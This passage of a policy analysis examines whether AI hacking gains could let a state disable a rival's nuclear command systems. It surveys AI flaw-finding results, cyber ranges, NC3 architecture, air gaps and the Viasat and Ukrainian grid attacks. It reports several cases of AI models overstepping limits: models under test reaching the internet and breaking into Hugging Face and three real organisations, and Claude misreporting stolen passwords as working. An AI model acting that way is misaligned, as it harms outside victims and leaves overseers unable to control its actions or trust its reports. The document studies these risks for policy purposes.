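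Staying ahead of a rival's repairs is harder in a disarming cyber strike than in ordinary hacking. A criminal can use a flaw the day he finds it, but a state that wants to hit thousands of systems in the same hour has to keep its earliest exploits working until the last one is ready, while the rival keeps making repairs. AI helps that state only if it shortens the preparation by more than it shortens the time each flaw goes unrepaired.

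### What the authors could cite

There was little evidence about AI and software flaws when the first of these texts appeared. Aschenbrenner's figures on zero-days describe human hackers, Mitre offered only a thought experiment, and Dean extrapolated far beyond the test he started from. Of these authors, only Amodei, who wrote his essay after Anthropic announced Mythos, could cite a model that had found many serious flaws.

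Later results therefore test most of these authors' predictions, and should not be presented as evidence the authors had when they wrote. Many of the results come from companies that sell AI models and benefit if people think the models are powerful.

### Finding flaws

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first flaw in real software four months after Aschenbrenner published his essay (Google Project Zero, 2024). Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had built the agent with Google DeepMind. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database program, whose developers fixed it the day they heard about it.

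Big Sleep's next well-known find is more relevant to a state that wants to save up flaws and use them all on one day. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes another SQLite flaw known only to attackers. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use it but, according to Techzine, could not identify the underlying fault. Big Sleep found it, and Google says it closed the flaw before anyone could exploit it. But these attackers had left signs of their preparations, and a government that left its stockpile untouched would give analysts fewer clues about where to look.

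The largest public test of AI systems that both find and repair flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, held in August 2025. Seven teams each entered a system that ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source software. A patch earned about three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed.

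DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. Accounts that give 77 and 61 percent use a total of 70 flaws, which DARPA has since corrected. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

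The conditions were easier than those a military hacker would face. Each project came with harnesses, small programs that feed input to the software, giving a search for flaws a starting point. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with varied inputs until it crashes, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws with no help from AI. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. To prove a flaw, a system only had to make the program misbehave, for instance by crashing it. No team had to build an exploit that took control of anything, so the final provides evidence about discovery and repair but little evidence about attack.

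The competition also showed how easily autonomous systems break down. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

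Smaller organisations can find flaws in well-tested software too. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the security firm AISLE's claim that its AI system discovered all twelve zero-days announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. If a specialist firm can do this, a state whose AI companies are somewhat behind probably can too.

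Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested the model. The testers placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then removed reports that were correct but unimportant.

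Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, would let an attacker remotely crash machines running that operating system, which is known mainly for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At that price, a government could afford to search every important program it could get a copy of.

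Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May the model had marked 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of them and judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws but only 62.4 percent to be serious ones. An earlier check of 198 reports was more favorable: the reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time. Even at the 62.4 percent rate, the 6,202 flaws would include nearly 3,900 serious ones.

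In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the launch "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because most of the flaws are still unrepaired. If Schneier is right about the other models, the first-strike argument is weaker, because a rival could find the same flaws with a less advanced model and repair them.

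### From a flaw to a working exploit

Many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe one that Mythos Preview found but could not turn into a working exploit. The flaw was in software that separates customers on shared computers. Until 2026 this was the usual outcome. In March, Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

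Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and earlier models took full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by the next morning.

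Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained the model specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvement in coding and reasoning. So a rival that catches up in general ability should gain it too, even without a hacking programme. A lead in exploits would then last about as long as the overall lead in AI, which is months by public estimates.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 gives two ways to qualify. A model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal. ("Hardened" means that the owner has deliberately made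 the system difficult to break into.)

This comes closest to the first premise of anything AI companies have said about their own products. But it is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and the label alone does not show which of the two descriptions the model met. Neither description requires the model to stay hidden for months or attack thousands of targets at once, and a model could meet both even if the victim quickly repaired its systems.

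### A simulated network with nobody defending it

Besides finding and exploiting single flaws, an intruder usually has to move from one computer in a network to the next, collecting passwords and privileges on the way. The AI Security Institute tests AI models on this with The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on an imitation company network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.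 Cooling Tower includes the kind of industrial equipment that Stuxnet attacked, and the April version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first.

The Last Ones has no staff or software watching for attacks, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms on a defended network. The model also starts with access to the network. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but that the test does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

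The lack of alarms on the range matters especially for a surprise attack. A model that succeeds six times in ten will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Failed attempts on the range use only computing time, but on a live military network any of them might alert the defenders, who could then search for the same technique everywhere else.

The institute also uses a set of shorter tasks to track how quickly models are improving. It measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May the institute could not say whether they were exceptions or the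 start of faster progress.

These figures are becoming less reliable as the models improve. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute let it process only a fortieth as much text as it allows models on the ranges. The tests therefore can't measure the limit of its ability. The institute is also unsure how long the hardest tasks take people, because it timed few experts on them.

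The ranges are also getting too easy. The best closed models now finish one of them, The Last Ones, in most attempts, so the main thing left to learn is how they perform against active defenders. The institute says it is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

### Attacks on live targets

A few incidents on real networks give a rough idea of how well AI can carry out attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude carried out most of the campaign, but it sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. A spy can check a false report and move on to another target, but a commander counting on every target to fail might not discover the error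 until the strike had begun.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, went further, and nobody ordered it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when, according to CSIS, the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal. They combined stolen passwords with previously unknown flaws. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

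These incidents support the first-strike argument on one point by showing that AI systems can break into real companies, not just simulated ones. They also suggest that comparing how quickly flaws are exploited and patched leaves out part of the danger, because a patch does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

None of the victims was a military command, though, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out only later that its own agents were probably responsible. An attacker preparing a disarming cyber strike would need to keep its access secret for much longer, across far more networks.

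### Writing patches and installing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. They have the advantage of being able to search the code before releasing it, and they do not need to build an exploit to justify a repair. Google's Chrome browser is the best-documented example. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the company fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions, more than in the previous 23 combined. AI systems sort the incoming reports, draft fixes for most of the flaws, criticise each other's drafts and write tests, and human developers review the results. In May, automatic checks caught more than 20 new flaws before they reached users.

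Google's CodeMender agent also repairs other organisations' software. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. It can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of flaws at once. This threatens an attacker's stockpile of exploits more than individual repairs do, because one rewrite could disable exploits for flaws that the defender never knew about.

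Repairs elsewhere have been much slower. In May, volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic 2026).

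| Flaws | Found or reported | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| Real flaws, AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Serious open-source flaws from Anthropic, May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Open-source flaws from Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The competition counted patches that an AI system wrote and the judges accepted. Anthropic counts patches that maintainers have released, but misses some released without an announcement. Many of its reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to respond. Still, the share of flaws patched was much lower when people had to check the repairs and release them in software that others depend on. Companies repairing their own code move faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than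 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

People have good reason to check AI-written patches. When Zhang and colleagues had a general coding agent running on an early 2025 model fix flaws from a competition, 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic tests turned out on inspection to be wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The best competition systems were right about 80 percent of the time, but a navy would be unwise to install patches on its ships if a fifth of the patches were faulty. Newer models probably write better patches, but nobody has published an equally careful check of them.

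A patch protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google calls this delay the "patch gap". Ordinary Chrome fixes take weeks to reach most users, and even an urgent fix does nothing until the user restarts the browser. Google is testing two security releases a week and working on updates that need no restart.

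AI makes the delay between the release of a fix and its installation more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned published fixes into working exploits without human help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. Such work had taken skilled people days or weeks. An attacker facing a military that installs updates slowly might need only a good model, a list of recent patches, and a way into its networks, without secret flaws or the world's best AI.

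Repairs also reach the rival, because much of the world runs the same open-source software. When an American company reports a flaw to the maintainers, the eventual patch protects Chinese users as well as American ones. A government that wanted to save the flaw for a strike would have to persuade the company not to report it, which would leave its own country exposed. Danzig's advice to patch at home and place exploits in the opponent's software is hard to follow when both sides use the same program.

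### Who gains, and when

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers might have the advantage during the transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but are now a standard tool for securing software. A 2026 RAND report on AI and future warfare also predicts that defence will benefit in the long run.

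Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. He expects some advantages to grow and others to shrink, and calls his assessments preliminary. Defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them, but attackers choose when to strike, and defenders have to keep their systems running while they repair them.

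The attacker's choice of timing matters more for a disarming strike than for most hacking. A bank that suffers more break-ins this year and fewer next year may be better off overall. A state that loses its ability to retaliate for one month may not get another chance, so it can take only limited reassurance from the expectation that defence will eventually win. Its safety depends on how fast it can repair its systems while the attacker's AI is ahead.

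A small lead might not be enough to exploit that period. If the rival's models can find most of the same flaws a few months later, the attacker has only those months, plus the time the rival takes to patch, before its stockpile of flaws starts to shrink. The slow repairs of 2026 suggest that patching could take longer than finding the flaws. A rival with mediocre AI and strict rules about installing updates might therefore be safer than one with excellent AI and old computers.

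### The distance to a military network

Most of the public results come from software whose source code the model could read. A command system may run on code that outsiders have never seen, so an attacker would first have to steal or capture a copy of the software. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can also find and exploit flaws in closed-source software by working backwards from the finished program, so an attacker might not need the source code but would still need the copy. Programs written for a single military get less benefit from the public search for flaws, since neither Google's agents nor volunteers will repair them.

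Military networks aren't necessarily well maintained, either. Armed forces buy a great deal of commercial software, and a radar or a ship may run the same version for years because each update needs testing and time out of service. Hendrycks and his co-authors described similar delays at utilities. A military network could have guards, monitoring and an air gap and still contain flaws that a current model, if it had access, would find in an afternoon.

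No one has publicly tested an AI system against a defended military network. The National Security Agency has had orders since 2024 to develop classified tests of AI hacking, so governments may have run such tests in secret. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that officials have seen much stronger or much weaker results than the AI Security Institute has published.

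## Whether nuclear command systems can be reached

An AI system that could find a software flaw within hours would still need access to the computer that contains it. In a strike meant to prevent nuclear retaliation, many of the target computers would be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Governments guard these computers closely, and many are old.

Almost all the public evidence about the vulnerability of nuclear command systems concerns American ones. This makes an American first strike hard to assess, because it would have to get into Chinese or Russian systems. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) expected other nuclear powers to have similar or worse vulnerabilities, but they had little evidence because governments keep the details secret.

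### The parts of the system

Gartzke and Lindsay divide NC3 into warning sensors, command centres, the nuclear forces themselves and the communications that connect them. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American system.

Warning of a missile attack starts with satellites that detect the heat of a launch, backed by large radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland. In 1979 a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same. The Pentagon then issued guidance favouring confirmation by two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This guards against false alarms, but it may help an attacker conceal a real attack, because blinding one type of sensor could be enough to delay confirmation.

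The president can give a launch order from the White House, Air Force One or the E-4B, a flying command post. Officers turn the decision into a short encrypted message and send it over several channels at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals that submarines can receive without surfacing. Aircraft can broadcast the very-low-frequency signals from long trailing antennas. Crews check the message against codes they hold under seal, and two people must confirm it. An intruder would have to defeat those checks to forge an order, or block every channel to stop one.

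| Part | What an intruder might do | Possible way in | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites and radars | Blind them or feed in false data | Ground stations, replacement parts, software that merges sensor data | A second kind of sensor |
| Command centres | Mislead leaders or cut them off from advisers | Insiders, connections between old and new equipment | Other centres underground and in the air |
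| Communications | Block, delay or forge orders | Satellites and networks that conventional forces also use | Several separate channels, authentication codes |
| Missiles, submarines and bombers | Spoil a launch or a missile's guidance | Maintenance, software updates, altered components | Three different kinds of force, launch by aircrews |

The effects in the second column largely follow Gartzke and Lindsay. Most of the access routes are inferences from how contractors and armed forces build, repair and share the equipment. Gartzke and Lindsay cite no case of hackers disabling a nuclear command system by any of these routes.

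Shared equipment may be the easiest way to reach nuclear command systems. According to Hays, the American satellites designed to carry launch orders through a nuclear war have mostly carried conventional traffic. That probably means more terminals, more users and more mistakes than on a network reserved for nuclear orders. Conventional traffic also gives an enemy an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites, so the victim may not be able to tell what the attack is for.

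### What the evidence showed before 2023

The Defense Science Board, an official advisory committee to the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in 2013. Its task force of 24 people spent 18 months on the subject and heard more than 50 briefings. The task force reported that the Pentagon's own red teams (staff who play the attacker) were "very successful at defeating our systems" with tools that anyone could download. It also warned about foreign-made components and reported that the department and its contractors had lost huge amounts of information about weapon designs.

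The red-team results are good evidence that American military networks were weak at the time, but they covered the Pentagon's systems in general, and the task force did not say that a red team had got into NC3. It concluded that nobody could afford to protect every military system against the most capable attackers, so the Pentagon should protect a few thoroughly, beginning with the nuclear forces. It recommended separate networks and reserve equipment for command systems.

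The Defense Science Board also explained that a government can't be sure a system is clean, because tests can reveal a weakness but can never prove that none remains. Investigators often found that an intruder had been inside a network for a year or more. A patient attacker could therefore have access to a nuclear command system without the owner knowing, and the owner of a clean system would have trouble confirming that it was clean.

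James Miller, a former under secretary of defense who co-chaired a later task force of the same board, told senators that American nuclear, conventional and cyber strike systems had to keep working even after the most advanced cyberattack, and that ensuring this was "not a simple task". Federal News Network reported that the task force wanted urgent work on missile submarines and heavy bombers, and advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default".

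Gartzke and Lindsay worked mainly from declassified records. In 1979 a task group at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, called the warning and communication systems "fragile". A Pentagon study two years later found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack and stay in contact with the nuclear forces. Both groups were considering nuclear blasts, jamming and sabotage, not hacking. The United States has since added safeguards and backup channels, but in 2015 auditors still found "known capability gaps or deficiencies".

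Gartzke and Lindsay reason from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 that whatever can happen to nuclear command, control and communications systems by mistake must be technically possible to cause on purpose. This is true but establishes very little, because the people on duty discovered the errors and recovered, and a deliberate attacker would have to prevent that. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge this, and describe the intelligence and planning that a real attack would need as formidable.

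Their most striking evidence is about American intentions. During the Cold War an East German intelligence officer obtained papers on a secret American programme called CANOPY WING, allegedly from a source in NATO. The papers described plans to short-circuit Soviet communications with microscopic carbon fibres, jam them just before an attack to prevent a counterattack, destroy command bunkers with precision weapons, and use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

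The papers, if genuine, show that American planners once looked for ways to stop Soviet retaliation by attacking the Soviet command system, but not that the methods worked. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy and think the planners would also have had to destroy the Soviet weapons, since paralysing the command system alone would have achieved nothing important. They consider it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added hacking to such plans, though they have no document confirming it.

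Later work gave more attention to the computers themselves. Hays draws on a 2018 paper on the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons, written by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis for the London think tank Chatham House, to argue that malware and false signals are most likely to get in where old equipment connects to newer digital components. He also cites Herbert Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) on the new weaknesses created by replacing analogue systems with digital ones. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) thought most nuclear states had some ability to penetrate a rival's NC3, but stressed how hard it would be to gain remote access and control the system covertly.

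### A secret that loses its value when told

Gartzke and Lindsay focus less on whether a state could break into NC3 than on what would happen if it did. They begin by noting that nuclear weapons are unusual because a government can show them off without making them much less dangerous. An enemy who knows all about a missile still can't count on stopping it, and Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and allowed satellites to observe their bases.

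Disclosing a cyber weapon usually ruins it, because the rival can then fix the vulnerability. A vague threat reveals less, but a state that was bluffing could make the same threat. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it with Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not have threatened its attack in advance because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

In a nuclear crisis, each side raises the risk of war, hoping the other will back down. How far each will go depends on how bad it expects a war to be. Suppose country A values a disputed territory at 10 and the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. It will stand firm as long as the chance of war stays below 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Now suppose A has secretly got into B's command system and believes it has an 80 percent chance of stopping B's retaliation. The expected harm from war falls to 200, so A will accept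 a risk of up to 5 percent. B doesn't know this, so once the risk passes 1 percent, it will wait for A to back down while A is still willing to stand firm.

A could end the misunderstanding by revealing the intrusion, but B would then repair its system and A would lose its advantage. So B continues to rely on a deterrent that may no longer work. B's allies may take risks too, because they think B can protect them.

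Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen in a crisis, depending on whether there has been an intrusion and what the victim knows:

| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because only the attacker knows |
| Victim detects something and can't repair it | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire early | The attacker can coerce the victim briefly, or the victim may fire early |
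| Victim detects something and repairs it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

A government that wrongly believes someone has broken into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems may make unnecessary concessions, or use its weapons while it thinks it still can. If the intrusion is real, even a successful repair doesn't return the two countries to where they were, because the victim has learned what its rival was preparing.

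Gartzke and Lindsay thought the risk was greatest between a strong state and a weak one. The United States would be much better at breaking into North Korea's nuclear command systems than North Korea would be at noticing, and North Korea might push a crisis to the brink of war in the false belief that its weapons still worked. A more capable target, such as China or Russia, would be more likely to detect the intrusion. The AI-era texts mostly concern those larger powers, so they apply the argument to the cases where Gartzke and Lindsay thought an intrusion was most likely to be detected.

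### Why these authors feared accidental war

A clean disarming strike requires the attacker to block every channel that could carry a launch order. Earlier scholars worried much more about war by miscalculation, mainly because hackers could cause it much more easily. An intrusion into one channel, or a mistaken belief about one, can make a crisis go wrong.

Stephen Cimbala, whom Gartzke and Lindsay discuss, feared miscalculation by a victim that notices the attack. When gaps suddenly appeared in its warning system, it would fire instead of waiting to see whether missiles arrived. Gartzke and Lindsay answer that a victim that discovers its weakness might equally decide to compromise, and that an undiscovered intrusion is the greater danger.

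James Acton argued in "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018) that the vulnerability of command systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. An attacker who disables a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may want only to hamper the conventional ones, but the victim also loses a channel for nuclear orders and may think a first strike has begun.

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical of most talk about cyberwar. They say that attacks on NC3 slightly increase the already tiny risk of nuclear war, but they think the increase matters because the harm would be so great.

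The texts that claim AI could disarm a rival make little use of this earlier work. Aschenbrenner and Mitre cite none of it to support their claims about hacking. They also start from the premise that a skilled attacker might get into important military systems, but they argue that this could lead to disarming a rival, which the earlier writers thought less likely than a blunder. In their essays, Mueller and Brundage still fear a blunder, but they worry about a state that attacks because it thinks its deterrent is about to fail, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry about a state that is too confident in a deterrent that has already failed.

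An AI lead probably makes more states afraid that their command systems are vulnerable and fewer overconfident that they are secure. When an American company announces a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, foreign governments learn that American hackers may have become much more capable, though they learn nothing about any particular intrusion. This gives them a reason to search their command systems and change their procedures. A state that developed the same ability in secret would be more likely to find its rival unprepared.

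### Air gaps

Delaney's point that nuclear states can air-gap their command systems comes from a list of arguments about superintelligence, not all of which he endorses. It depends on the difference between skill and access, because even an AI system a hundred times as skilled at hacking as any person can't send data along a cable that doesn't exist.

Malware can cross an air gap, as Stuxnet did, probably on a removable drive. Somebody has to install software on an isolated computer, replace its broken parts and bring it new data, and each visit is a chance to carry malware in. The intruder then loses contact with the malware, as Stuxnet's operators probably did, and so has to know a great deal about the system beforehand.

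A nuclear command system also can't be completely isolated, because it has to receive signals from far away. Radars pick up echoes, satellites transmit data, and submarines receive radio messages. An attacker might still put false information into those channels without crossing the air gap, as the simulated voices in CANOPY WING would have done. But an encrypted message of a few characters gives an intruder far less opportunity than an internet connection, and much of the equipment was designed to withstand interference.

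Old equipment can make nuclear command systems less vulnerable to cyberattack in some ways and more vulnerable in others. Hays writes that many core systems are old or analogue, which reduces their exposure to some modern attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay attribute part of the systems' vulnerability to antiquated infrastructure. Both views may be right, since an old radio is hard to hack on its own but easier to reach once it is connected to a new computer.

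How well an air gap isolates a system depends on the government that maintains it, and outsiders can't inspect the gap. Delaney says only that states can isolate their systems. In 2013 the Defense Science Board found that nearly every conceivable component of the US Department of Defense was networked. It wanted the nuclear forces kept separate, which implies that they were not yet separate enough.

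### Backup launch arrangements

Another objection is that reaching the main command system may not matter if somebody else can still order a launch. Goldstein and Salib expected nuclear states to delegate more launch authority as AI threats grow. Some such arrangements already exist.

According to Hays, if the American command centres on the ground fail, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations with a staff of about 20, under classified rules for passing down authority. The crew of the E-6B, which also broadcasts to submarines, can send launch commands directly to the land-based missiles. An attacker who had penetrated the Pentagon's computers would therefore also have to deal with aircraft that may already be flying.

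Each new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. The letters are on paper and kept in safes, so a cyberattack cannot reach them. Cutting every link to a submarine would create the situation its letter was written for. The letter might tell the captain not to fire, but an attacker could hardly rely on that. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders.

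Backup systems also have weaknesses. The American command aircraft need airfields, tankers and safe airspace, and the E-4B is an ageing version of the Boeing 747. The aircraft use some of the same satellites as other users, and their software needs constant updates. An attacker with access to components shared by the main system and its backups might weaken both together.

A crew with the authority to launch also needs the means to do so. Most American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. Hays reports a belief that commanders at the highest levels hold the codes and send them with the launch order. If so, a crew that has lost contact may be unable to fire even if it is certain that war has begun. A government can solve this by giving out the codes early, but it then relies more on each crew's judgement. The locks exist because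 officials in the 1960s worried about losing control of the weapons to their own officers.

These arrangements don't make NC3 unreachable, but they mean an attacker would have to reach scattered aircraft, submarines and people rather than a few headquarters. Much of the detail is secret, so the attacker would also have to find out which backups exist.

### New equipment and new ways in

The United States is replacing much of its NC3. Hays says that moving from analogue to digital equipment offers speed and resilience, but also creates vulnerabilities to hacking that the old systems didn't have. The work involves hundreds of connected components. Strategic Command has led it since 2018, but several other organisations share responsibility, so a weak connection between two programmes can more easily go unnoticed.

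The present warning system depends on a few large satellites, which General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is adding many smaller satellites in different orbits, and an enemy would find it much harder to shoot down enough of them. But if they all run the same software, a hacker who finds one flaw might reach them all. Some of the new networks also haven't gone through nuclear certification, the formal check that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack.

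AI used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could itself give attackers a way in. The United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the most critical parts of NC3, and Congress has declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a launch order. But Strategic Command is exploring AI to help people make decisions, and engineers are studying its use for merging data from different sensors. In Hays's fictional crisis between Russia and NATO, hackers spend the preceding months mapping weaknesses in NC3 and "poisoning", or corrupting, the data from which AI systems learn. An air gap offers little protection against poisoned data, because the system's owner carries the data across the gap. Hays recommends choosing resilience over speed and having independent teams test the AI systems by attacking them.

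Anthropic's Mythos and its successors make some of these routes more plausible. Because Mythos Preview can work without source code, a state that stole software for a radar or a radio years ago might now find flaws in it that its own analysts missed. To use those flaws, the state would still have to deliver an exploit to the real machine.

Current AI seems most likely to help deliver an attack by breaking into suppliers. The best models can now take over simulated networks in the AI Security Institute's tests once they have access, and a small company that makes components or writes maintenance software probably has a similar office network. An intruder could then alter a part or an update and wait for the armed forces to install it. Since military equipment can go years without an update, an attacker that began only after gaining a lead of four to eight months could lose that lead before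 the altered part reached a submarine.

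## Whether intrusions can disable a military at once and for long enough

An attacker that has broken into a rival's networks still has to make the important systems fail together and keep them from recovering. How long they must stay down depends on the plan. An attacker that follows up with missiles may need only minutes. To stop an army from fighting, the systems must stay down for days or weeks, and an attacker that relies on hacking alone has to keep the victim's forces disabled until the victim gives in.

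Stuxnet damaged machines slowly and in secret, so it is weak evidence about whether a cyberattack can cause sudden failure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is better evidence, because Russia is among the most capable hacking states and had good reason to use its best attacks on the first day.

### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion began, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the satellite's users. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

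According to Viasat's incident report, the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN, which gives staff remote access to a private network. They moved to the part of the network used to manage customers' modems and sent ordinary management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to connect. Because one control system could reach all the modems, the attackers didn't have to break into each one separately.

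The attack on Viasat's satellite modems at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is among the closest publicly known operations to what a disarming cyber strike requires. The modems dropped off the network within about an hour, when Russia most wanted confusion. Many customers had to wait for new equipment, and by the end of March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

But the attackers disabled only part of one communications system. The satellite kept working, as did the service that Viasat ran directly for governments and aircraft. A factory reset could restore the affected modems. The attack also spread well beyond Ukraine. A German manufacturer lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

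It is hard to say how much this helped the invasion. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said that the army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. Ukrainian units also had radios and mobile phones, and the first terminals for Starlink, another satellite service, arrived within days. The Russian army failed to take Kyiv and left the north of the country by early April.

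Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, write that Russia's opening cyberattacks were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. After that, they write, Russian hackers rarely coordinated with the troops and mostly collected intelligence for missile and drone strikes. One explanation Lohn mentions is that Russian commanders gave their hackers too little time to prepare. If so, AI that shortened the preparation might have made the first day much worse for Ukraine.

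### Blackouts in Ukraine

Hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence had attacked Ukraine's electricity supply before. In December 2015 they cut off about 225,000 customers of three power companies, after more than six months inside the companies' networks. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

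The Ukrainian power companies hacked in 2015 recovered quickly because people could still work the switches by hand. Lohn counts such people as a form of resilience, since hackers can't control them directly. He warns that organisations that hand this work to AI may remove the manual controls, and that their staff may forget how to use any that remain. A military that automated heavily could therefore become easier to disable than those companies were, even if attackers became no more skilled.

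### Speed, intensity and control

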